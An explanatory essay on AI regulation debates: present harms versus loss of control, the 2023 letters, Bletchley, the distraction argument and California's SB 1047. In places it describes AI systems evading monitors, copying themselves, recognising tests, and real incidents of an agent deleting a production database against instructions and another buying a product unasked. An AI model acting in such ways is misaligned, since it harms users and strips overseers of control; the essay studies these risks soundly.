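# Should AI regulation be built on present-day limits of machine capability or on possible future loss of control?

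## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose which dangers their rules should address. Some dangers have already hurt people. If hiring software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, a legislature can forbid employers to use it. Rejected applicants can testify, and an auditor can feed the software matched CVs and measure the gap. A legislature could also require every developer of a powerful AI model to keep the ability to shut it down. If no developer has yet tried to shut down a model and failed, lawmakers have no victims to hear from and no accident to study, and the rule guards against an event that may happen in a few years or never.

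Since 2023, policymakers and scholars have argued over how much of AI law should resemble the shutdown rule. The present-limits approach would base regulation on what AI systems can do now and on harms already seen. The anticipatory approach would also prepare for capabilities that systems do not yet have but may gain. One statute can contain both kinds of rule, so the dispute is mostly about priority, cost, and how much evidence lawmakers need before imposing a duty.

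### Models, agents and compute

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following steps a programmer wrote out. Its developer trains it by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of tasks, from translation to programming. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier model may be an ordinary one a year later, so a law that applies to frontier models needs a way to identify which models it covers.

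An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools with little human direction. A chatbot might suggest a flight and leave the user to book it, while an agent can open the airline's site, compare fares, fill in the form and pay. Much of the worry about losing control is about agents, because their mistakes take effect before anyone has read the output.

Lawmakers often sort models by compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training the largest models takes 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) or more. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Such thresholds are attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model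 will be able to do.

The figure is only a proxy for ability, though, and it has become a less reliable one. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A capability threshold avoids this problem by tying safeguards to measured ability, but it depends on good tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

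### What loss of control means

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This definition follows a report by Bengio and colleagues that reviews the science for governments, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the idea long before today's systems existed. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think it could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

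In active loss of control, an AI system works against human oversight, for instance by disabling a monitor or copying itself to other computers. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer supervise them. Bengio and colleagues report small-scale evidence of habits that could lead to the passive form. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumours unaided fell by about 6% after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. Neither result is close to loss of control. But the passive form exposes a gap in the shutdown rule, because a bank that cannot run without its AI may be unwilling to use a working off switch.

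Loss of control can be fast or slow. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that some researchers are thinking of a powerful system breaking out of a laboratory, others of a dependence on AI that builds up over years, and others of failures in systems already in use.

People therefore use one phrase for events of wildly different size. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, tried to put the events on a scale. Working at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. The team compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how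 hard it is to stop the harm once it has started), and proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In 2025 a coding system wiped a production database although its instructions forbade any change. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
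- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Human extinction is the standard case.

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded range and four, all of them extinctions, in the strict one. Even the least costly scenario came to about $30 billion. The team inferred from this that writers on loss of control do not mean everyday failures, and the rest of their report uses the term only for the bounded and strict degrees.

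The measurement is rough because the team used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, which leaves a single ranking by cost. A survey of imagined disasters also shows only how writers use a phrase, not how likely any of the disasters is. Still, the degrees are useful for thinking about law because the available evidence for each is so different. Regulators can base a rule against deviation on records of real incidents, but they could never do this for strict loss of control, because even one incident would be too late. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, warns that confusing the degrees risks both overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones. Some legal definitions do confuse them. The European Union's, read literally, would cover the wiped database.

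In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that this literature seldom defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, and one group may have it where another has lost it. People can also lose some of it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything. They conclude that the potential for loss of control already exists and has for a long time.

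That is probably too broad to trigger a legal duty, since many ordinary breakdowns would qualify. But the claim "AI cannot yet escape control" may be true of the strict degree and false of deviation, so anyone who makes it needs to say which they mean.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires an AI system to be sufficiently capable, to have a harmful propensity, and to be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity to act on that propensity.

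Capability is what a system is able to do. The abilities relevant to loss of control include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising a test, evading monitors and making working copies of itself. A system would need to combine several of these in the real world over long periods. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough and how advanced each ability would have to be.

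Propensity is what a system tends to do when it is able. A system might undermine oversight because somebody told it to, but the more common concern is misalignment, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intended. Misalignment can arise without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Its training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching that location equally, and the developers had no reason to notice the difference until the coin was somewhere else.

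How a system is deployed determines what it can access and what it may do there. A customer-service chatbot has no access to the cloud computers where it might run a copy of itself, but an agent that manages those computers does.

Because all three have to coincide, a lawmaker can work on any one of them. Stix and colleagues favour the last. They argue that nobody has settled which capabilities are dangerous or at what level, but that a government or company can already restrict the tools and permissions an AI system receives, especially in places like power grids and military networks. Few other measures should appeal to both camps, since limiting what an agent may delete prevents the database wipes that happen today, whether or not anything worse ever happens. But wide access also makes agents useful, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen such limits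 over time.

### Four claims in one sentence

"AI cannot escape human control, so the law should deal with present harms" sounds like a single position. To hold up, it needs four claims:

1. Current systems cannot escape control. (A fact, which tests and incidents can refute.)
2. This will stay true for some years. (A forecast.)
3. Law should wait for proof of the danger. (A value judgment about which error is worse.)
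4. Once proof arrives, law can catch up in time. (A claim about institutions.)

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". In the same sentence, they added that decisions made today will shape whether future systems do. Their report recommends no policy, but they evidently saw no contradiction between the two claims.

The forecast needs separate support. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They also report that the length of task an agent can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Findings about the models available at any one time should therefore not be relied on for long, though the trend does not predict that AI will escape human control.

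Some arithmetic shows what is at issue in the claim about waiting. Suppose a rule costs society C whether or not the danger is real. The danger has probability p, would cause a loss D, and the rule would avert a share r of that loss. On average the rule pays for itself if

p × r × D > C.

The least costly scenario that Stix and colleagues priced would cause about $30 billion in losses. If it had a one in a hundred chance of happening, and a rule would halve the loss, the rule would be worth up to $150 million. At one in ten thousand, it would be worth up to $1.5 million. (Both probabilities are invented.) Better evidence would narrow the range for p and r, but a legislature would still have to decide how sure it must be before it acts, and whether averages are the right guide when the loss cannot be repaired. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind the "evidence dilemma", since rules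 made early may be useless and rules that wait for proof may come after the harm.

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. How much this matters depends on the degree of loss of control, because a legislature could still pass a law to prevent another event after a bounded one, but not after a strict one.

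So a person can accept the first claim and reject the other three. Suppose an official agrees that no present model could resist a shutdown but expects one that could within five years. She thinks a needless rule is a smaller mistake than failing to prevent a catastrophe, and she has watched bills take years to become law. She will want the shutdown duty now. A colleague may share her view of present models and her forecast but still prefer to wait because he trusts parliament to act within weeks of a serious warning, and no test of an AI system would settle their disagreement.

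### The Collingridge dilemma

The choice between acting early and acting late also arises with other technologies. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, the technology is part of daily life and changing it is slow and expensive.

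Writers on AI regulation often cite the dilemma, usually as a reason for pessimism. Collingridge did not think it insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, and most of his work was on remedies. Those that Genus and Stirling list in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* include keeping other technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, keeping decisions easy to correct, and managing how a technology becomes entrenched. Collingridge preferred many small units to a few very large ones, because a society that relies on a few large installations finds it harder to reverse its decisions.

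*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two options for lawmakers. They can keep rules flexible enough to follow new knowledge, or try to predict early which futures a technology may bring. The present-limits approach relies more on flexibility, and the anticipatory approach more on prediction.

Both sides can draw on Collingridge. Laws become entrenched too, and a bad rule passed early may be as hard to remove as a bad technology, which favours waiting. But his remedies assume that a society that discovers a problem late can still correct it, though with difficulty. That is true of hiring software and probably of bounded loss of control, but strict loss of control cannot be corrected late, so flexibility alone is not enough to deal with it.

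### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a doctrine in environmental law for dangers that science has not yet confirmed. It grew out of German clean-air policy in the 1970s and has weaker and stronger versions, which people in the AI dispute do not always distinguish.

The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under this version, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but they may still weigh costs and decide against a measure. The strong version shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. They must show that it is safe, and in the strictest formulations they may not proceed until they have.

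*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, falls somewhere between the two. It argues that the human right to life already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, because conclusive evidence may come too late. It thus turns Rio's permission into a duty. It does not call for abandoning AI, whose benefits it describes as too great to forgo. The argument is weakest on what triggers the duty. If the size of a feared harm is enough, however unclear its probability, then many speculative dangers would oblige states to act, so the argument needs a minimum standard of plausibility to exclude them.

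Critics of precaution object mainly that it fails a cost-benefit test, because it gives up the gains of a new technology to avoid harms that may never come. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) replies that an extra safeguard adds a fixed expense, while the cost of delaying action can multiply. If an AI system connected to critical infrastructure fails, the failure can spread to other systems that depend on it, and the resulting cost may be orders of magnitude larger than that of the safeguard. The reply is sound, but it covers only closely interconnected systems, and the paper claims only that cost-benefit analysis can favour precaution "in certain cases".

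The two versions lead to very different laws when applied to the shutdown duty. The weak version lets a legislature require a tested shutdown procedure before any model has resisted shutdown, provided the procedure's burden is small compared with the harm it could prevent. The strictest version would bar developers from releasing a new model until they had shown that no failure, foreseen or unforeseen, would make it impossible to recall. Apollo Research notes that no complex technology has ever met such a standard, so in practice the strictest version would ban the release of new models.

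## 2023: present harms or future dangers

Years before any legislature considered a rule against loss of control, well-known AI researchers argued that it was too early to work on the problem. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared it to overpopulation on Mars. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said people might face that problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he also complained that fear of evil AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He thought job losses were the more serious problem.

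Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers later made them very reliable. In October 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, he likened AI regulation to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. In an interview that CoinGeek quoted, he said debate about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) was "very premature until we have a design" for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

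These comparisons rest on the idea that a safety rule needs a design to apply to. In 1930 no regulator could have said how often to inspect a turbine blade. This is a good argument against detailed technical standards for machines that nobody has built. It is much weaker against rules about how companies behave, such as a duty to test new models and report the results, because a company can follow those whatever the design. LeCun himself said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". His reassurance depended on somebody running the tests that would reveal the danger and then being willing to stop.

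The argument also no longer applies once a design exists. LeCun thought none did because, in his view, the models of 2023 could not plan or really reason, and tests could show that later models can do both.

### The letters and statements of 2023

The disagreement became a public fight in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, and the total later passed 31,000. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers were to agree on protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This requirement comes close to the strong version of the precautionary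 principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Much of the letter, however, concerned nearer problems such as propaganda and lost jobs, and its signatories asked for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. They wanted to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. The laboratories did not pause, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later judged that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

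The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that Mitchell had co-written. On 31 March she and her co-authors replied through the DAIR Institute, computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research organisation. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, supported the call for watermarks but objected to "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. They argued that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed the neglect of these harms on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and holding them accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most harmed by AI, including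 immigrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say.

They went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it called for liability and watermarks. Their argument about responsibility, which they said lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", was stronger. If people describe a model as a mind with its own aims, they may blame the machine for harm that a company caused. The argument holds even if loss of control is possible, because a model that escaped oversight would still have had a developer who chose to train it and connect it to other computers.

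On 30 May a different group of signatories published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement contained no proposal for a law. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

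*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)*, a reply published the next day, distinguished importance from urgency. It argued that the pandemic was still going on and that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, it argued, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. That was a fair challenge to the company heads. But a distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes as long as the danger takes to arrive.

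Schneier (2023), one of the signatories, had second thoughts almost immediately. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he should learn not to sign group statements, and that he expected people to see any new security risks "coming long before they get here". If he is right about the warning signs, waiting is much safer. He still thought catastrophic risk from AI and robots was worth worrying about, because such systems affect the world directly and a single flaw can compromise every copy.

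In June the editors of the journal *Nature* argued for focusing on present harms in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", but that discussing and containing actual risks was. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people should not care about both. With Connelly, he made a sharper criticism in *Nature and the machines*, arguing that the editors had not considered the consequences of being wrong. Because extinction cannot be undone, calling the danger speculative is not enough reason to dismiss it, though its irreversibility does not show how probable it is.

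Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, said that a focus on controlling systems that do not exist yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon", when AI was already reinforcing biases and might leak private information. Her objection is strong against a law whose duties begin only when some future model appears, because today's companies could support such a law without having to change what they do now. It does not apply to the pause letter, because the proposed pause would have bound the leading laboratories immediately.

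### The Bletchley summit

The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO, called the summit "a closed door event", preoccupied with remote risks and dominated by the companies that built AI systems. They wrote of people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender because of their postcode.

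In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a non-binding statement, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing bias, privacy and fairness. They also warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They welcomed work already under way in other forums on everyday harms, but set out a new agenda of shared research and risk-based national policies for frontier models.

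The new institutions reflected the same division. The UK government told Parliament that it had launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and do safety research. It had also commissioned a report, led by Bengio, on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which grew into the International AI Safety Report. The critics' letter led to no comparable institution for workers or loan applicants. This is some evidence that governments favored future dangers when they allocated new money and expertise, though an international meeting may simply have been a better place to discuss frontier models than British hiring law.

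### The distraction argument

Many of the critics in 2023 relied on the same argument, which needs three premises:

1. Public and political attention is limited.
2. Talk of future danger takes attention away from present harms.
3. AI companies gain from the shift, so they have a reason to encourage it.

From these the critics concluded that warnings about the future leave present harms with less regulation than they would otherwise get.

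Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited, but new interest in AI may draw it from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say, for instance, that such talk feeds hype and investment. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase hype, critics would still have to show that the hype drew attention from present harms.

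The companies' interest is easier to document. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the US government that it license those it trusted to train AI models. According to The Conversation, Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat", meaning they would keep competitors out. Arbel, Tokson and Lin add in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Altman acknowledged catastrophic risks while lobbying against many forms of regulation in the short term. But other companies benefit from the opposite argument. Arnold and Toner (2024) quote a technology executive in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* who wanted no regulation until meaningful harm was happening. A company's motive is therefore weak evidence of which danger is real.

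Critics who call future dangers a "distraction" also assume part of what they need to prove. If loss of control were likely within a few years, shifting attention towards it would be justified. Their argument therefore still depends on an estimate of how serious the future danger is.

### What the experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about the future reduce concern about the present. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

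Some participants saw five news headlines with opening lines about existential risks from AI. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

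The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
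| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm, though in June the rise on a ten-point version of the capability question was no longer significant after the correction. Ratings of immediate harm rose in February, when they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. Only the drop in perceived impact in May fits that argument, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

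This is fairly good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers forget present harms, but it is much weaker evidence about lawmakers. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a committee with only one free week has to choose between frontier models and hiring software. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also unlike months of lobbying and news coverage. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accordingly treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

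The evidence on legislators is thin and mixed. A House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe. Those legislators had heard the warnings and kept their priorities. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as the testing of powerful models. Neither case shows what the politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the Bletchley summit is some evidence that the warnings did shift priorities.

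Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups and have an interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, though, campaigners who want rules against loss of control have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

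### Measures that serve both aims

By 2024 several writers were arguing that lawmakers did not have to choose. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, named measures that they thought would reduce both kinds of risk:

- **Red teaming**, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They can check whether it produces toxic text and, in the same exercise, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and how easily people can manipulate it.
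- **Government screening before release**, which they expect laws against present harms might require. It would also give officials a chance to catch a dangerous system early.
- **Rules on ownership and corporate governance**, which help to make companies obey existing law and could discourage them from racing to release unsafe models.
- **Tort liability**, the duty to compensate people for harm. A carmaker that must pay for crashes of its self-driving cars has a reason to test them carefully in new surroundings, and the habit would carry over to more capable systems.

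Tokson and colleagues also argued on political grounds that once a law on present harms exists, amending it is easier than writing a new one. They added that concern about catastrophe may win votes for a broad AI law from people who care little about privacy or discrimination. The organisers of the Bletchley protest letter had accepted part of this reasoning when they wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

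Arnold and Toner proposed a longer list of measures for the two camps to share: better methods of measuring what AI systems can do, independent auditors, a public system for tracking incidents, and mandatory disclosure of test results and training data. Incident tracking is the clearest example of how one measure can serve both camps. An investigator who records that an agent deleted a company's files helps that company's customers now and gives researchers a case of an agent ignoring its instructions.

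### Where the aims compete

Tokson and colleagues went further, claiming there is "little reason to think" that addressing one category of risk will impede addressing others. That seems too optimistic about regulators. Arnold and Toner describe even the lead US agencies as typically underfunded and short of staff who understand AI. They want governments to pay for more such staff, which would help with both kinds of risk. Until then, an engineer who spends a month checking a hiring tool for bias cannot spend it checking whether a frontier model evades its monitors. Both jobs may count as red teaming, but they need different tests and often different specialists.

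Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* offers a partial solution. It assigns problems such as bias and worker exploitation mainly to governments, which already have regulations and standards for them. For uncontrollable AI, it relies more on private safety research and careful development, with governments funding research and regulating models. This division would reduce the competition for staff, but it would leave AI companies to do much of the work on the danger they are creating.

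A law's scope can also force a choice. A compute threshold covers only the largest models, so it leaves out a small one that rejects job applicants unfairly. A hiring law covers that small model but doesn't apply to a frontier model that nobody uses for hiring. Legislators can pass both, but each bill needs time and votes, and Arnold and Toner found that most of the dozens of AI bills in Congress had made little progress.

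Some rules would reduce one danger but worsen another. Tokson and colleagues count it as an advantage that regulation might deter open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), because such models are hard to regulate. Anyone who fears loss of control has reason to agree, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. But Gebru and colleagues had named the concentration of power as a harm that AI was already causing, and restrictions on open models would probably leave the largest companies with fewer competitors. Legislators would have to decide how much concentration of power to accept now in return for protection against a danger that may never occur.

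## 2024: the California veto and the demand for evidence first

In 2024 the argument about future dangers moved from open letters into a bill. At the end of August California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put legal duties on developers of the largest AI models before any had caused a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill mattered well beyond California. Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. According to Fortune (2024), the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, noted that it would also bind companies based elsewhere if they served Californians.

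### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a model as "covered" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

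Because a model had to pass both tests, cheaper computing would have increased the number of operations a developer could use before the bill applied. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million one year and half as much the next, the developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations in the second year without being covered.

An early draft also included a capability test, which would have exempted developers from many of the duties if they reasonably ruled out that a model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one. This exemption would have written the present-limits argument into the statute, since the developer of a demonstrably harmless model would have owed the state little. Amendments from a California State Assembly committee removed it, so developers of large models had the same basic duties whether or not their models were dangerous.

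The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same toll from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
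- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill came closest to covering active loss of control in its clause on models acting with limited oversight. The clause depended on how much damage a model caused, regardless of whether people could regain control afterwards. Its $500 million threshold would have included some events that Stix and colleagues, whose threshold is about $1.4 billion, would class only as deviation. The list did not mention passive loss of control.

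Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The protocol would have had to describe when the developer would carry out a shutdown, and the developer would have had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down the machines their customers rented.

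After training, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could neither release the model nor use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

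The common criticism that the bill punished companies before any harm had occurred was only partly true of the final version. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order against any violation, so a developer that trained a covered model without a shutdown capability could have faced a lawsuit even if nobody was hurt. But the large fines applied only when a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that only just passed the cost test.

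### Objections based on present limits

In a commentary for *Fortune*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, that the bill's size threshold was arbitrary, and that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody else might delete. She found it most alarming that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Several members of Congress shared her objections.

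The complaint about bias and deepfakes is the same as the distraction argument of 2023, and California's record is some evidence against it. Newsom wrote that in the 30 days before the veto he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI. The legislature that passed SB 1047 had evidently addressed present harms as well.

Li's fear about the kill switch had some basis when she wrote. Four days earlier, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), had sent Wiener a legal letter pointing out that the draft's shutdown duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it. The final text limited the duty to models that the developer controls, so developers would not have had to recall copies that others had downloaded. On predicting every use, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill concerned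 a few severe harms and required only reasonable safeguards against them.

Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had dismissed worries about evil AI, argued in TIME that the bill regulated the wrong thing. He wrote that an electric motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor. He urged Newsom not to act out of fear of "hypothetical harms" and wanted more research to find harms that people had not yet identified.

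Ng's analogy works well for misuse, where a person chooses the application, but less well for an agent that departs from its task, because a motor does not choose what to do with the machine around it. A rule for medical devices or social media feeds would also not cover a model that evades its monitors inside the developer's data centre, before the model is used in any application.

Yann LeCun disputed the forecast behind the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter supporting it, and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed them. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he blamed on their inexperience and on their overestimating their employers' lead. The employees had seen unreleased systems, though that does not make them good forecasters. LeCun also warned that without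 open-source models AI start-ups "will just die", The Nation (2024) reported.

Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the present-limits case in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He compared AI models to databases and called them neutral tools. He thought it "highly unlikely" that they would go rogue, and described safety concerns as largely "science fiction and theoretical". In his view, criminals might use AI to work faster and on a larger scale, but their methods, such as phishing and deepfakes, stayed the same. He wanted the law to punish malicious users and not hold model makers liable. In its letter, the firm added that making weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes.

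Existing criminal law deters people who would misuse a model, which weakens part of the case for the bill. But it does little to prevent the harm covered by the clause on autonomous conduct, where there may be no human criminal to prosecute. Midha also gave no measurements to support his confidence that models would not go rogue, and his firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, by its own count.

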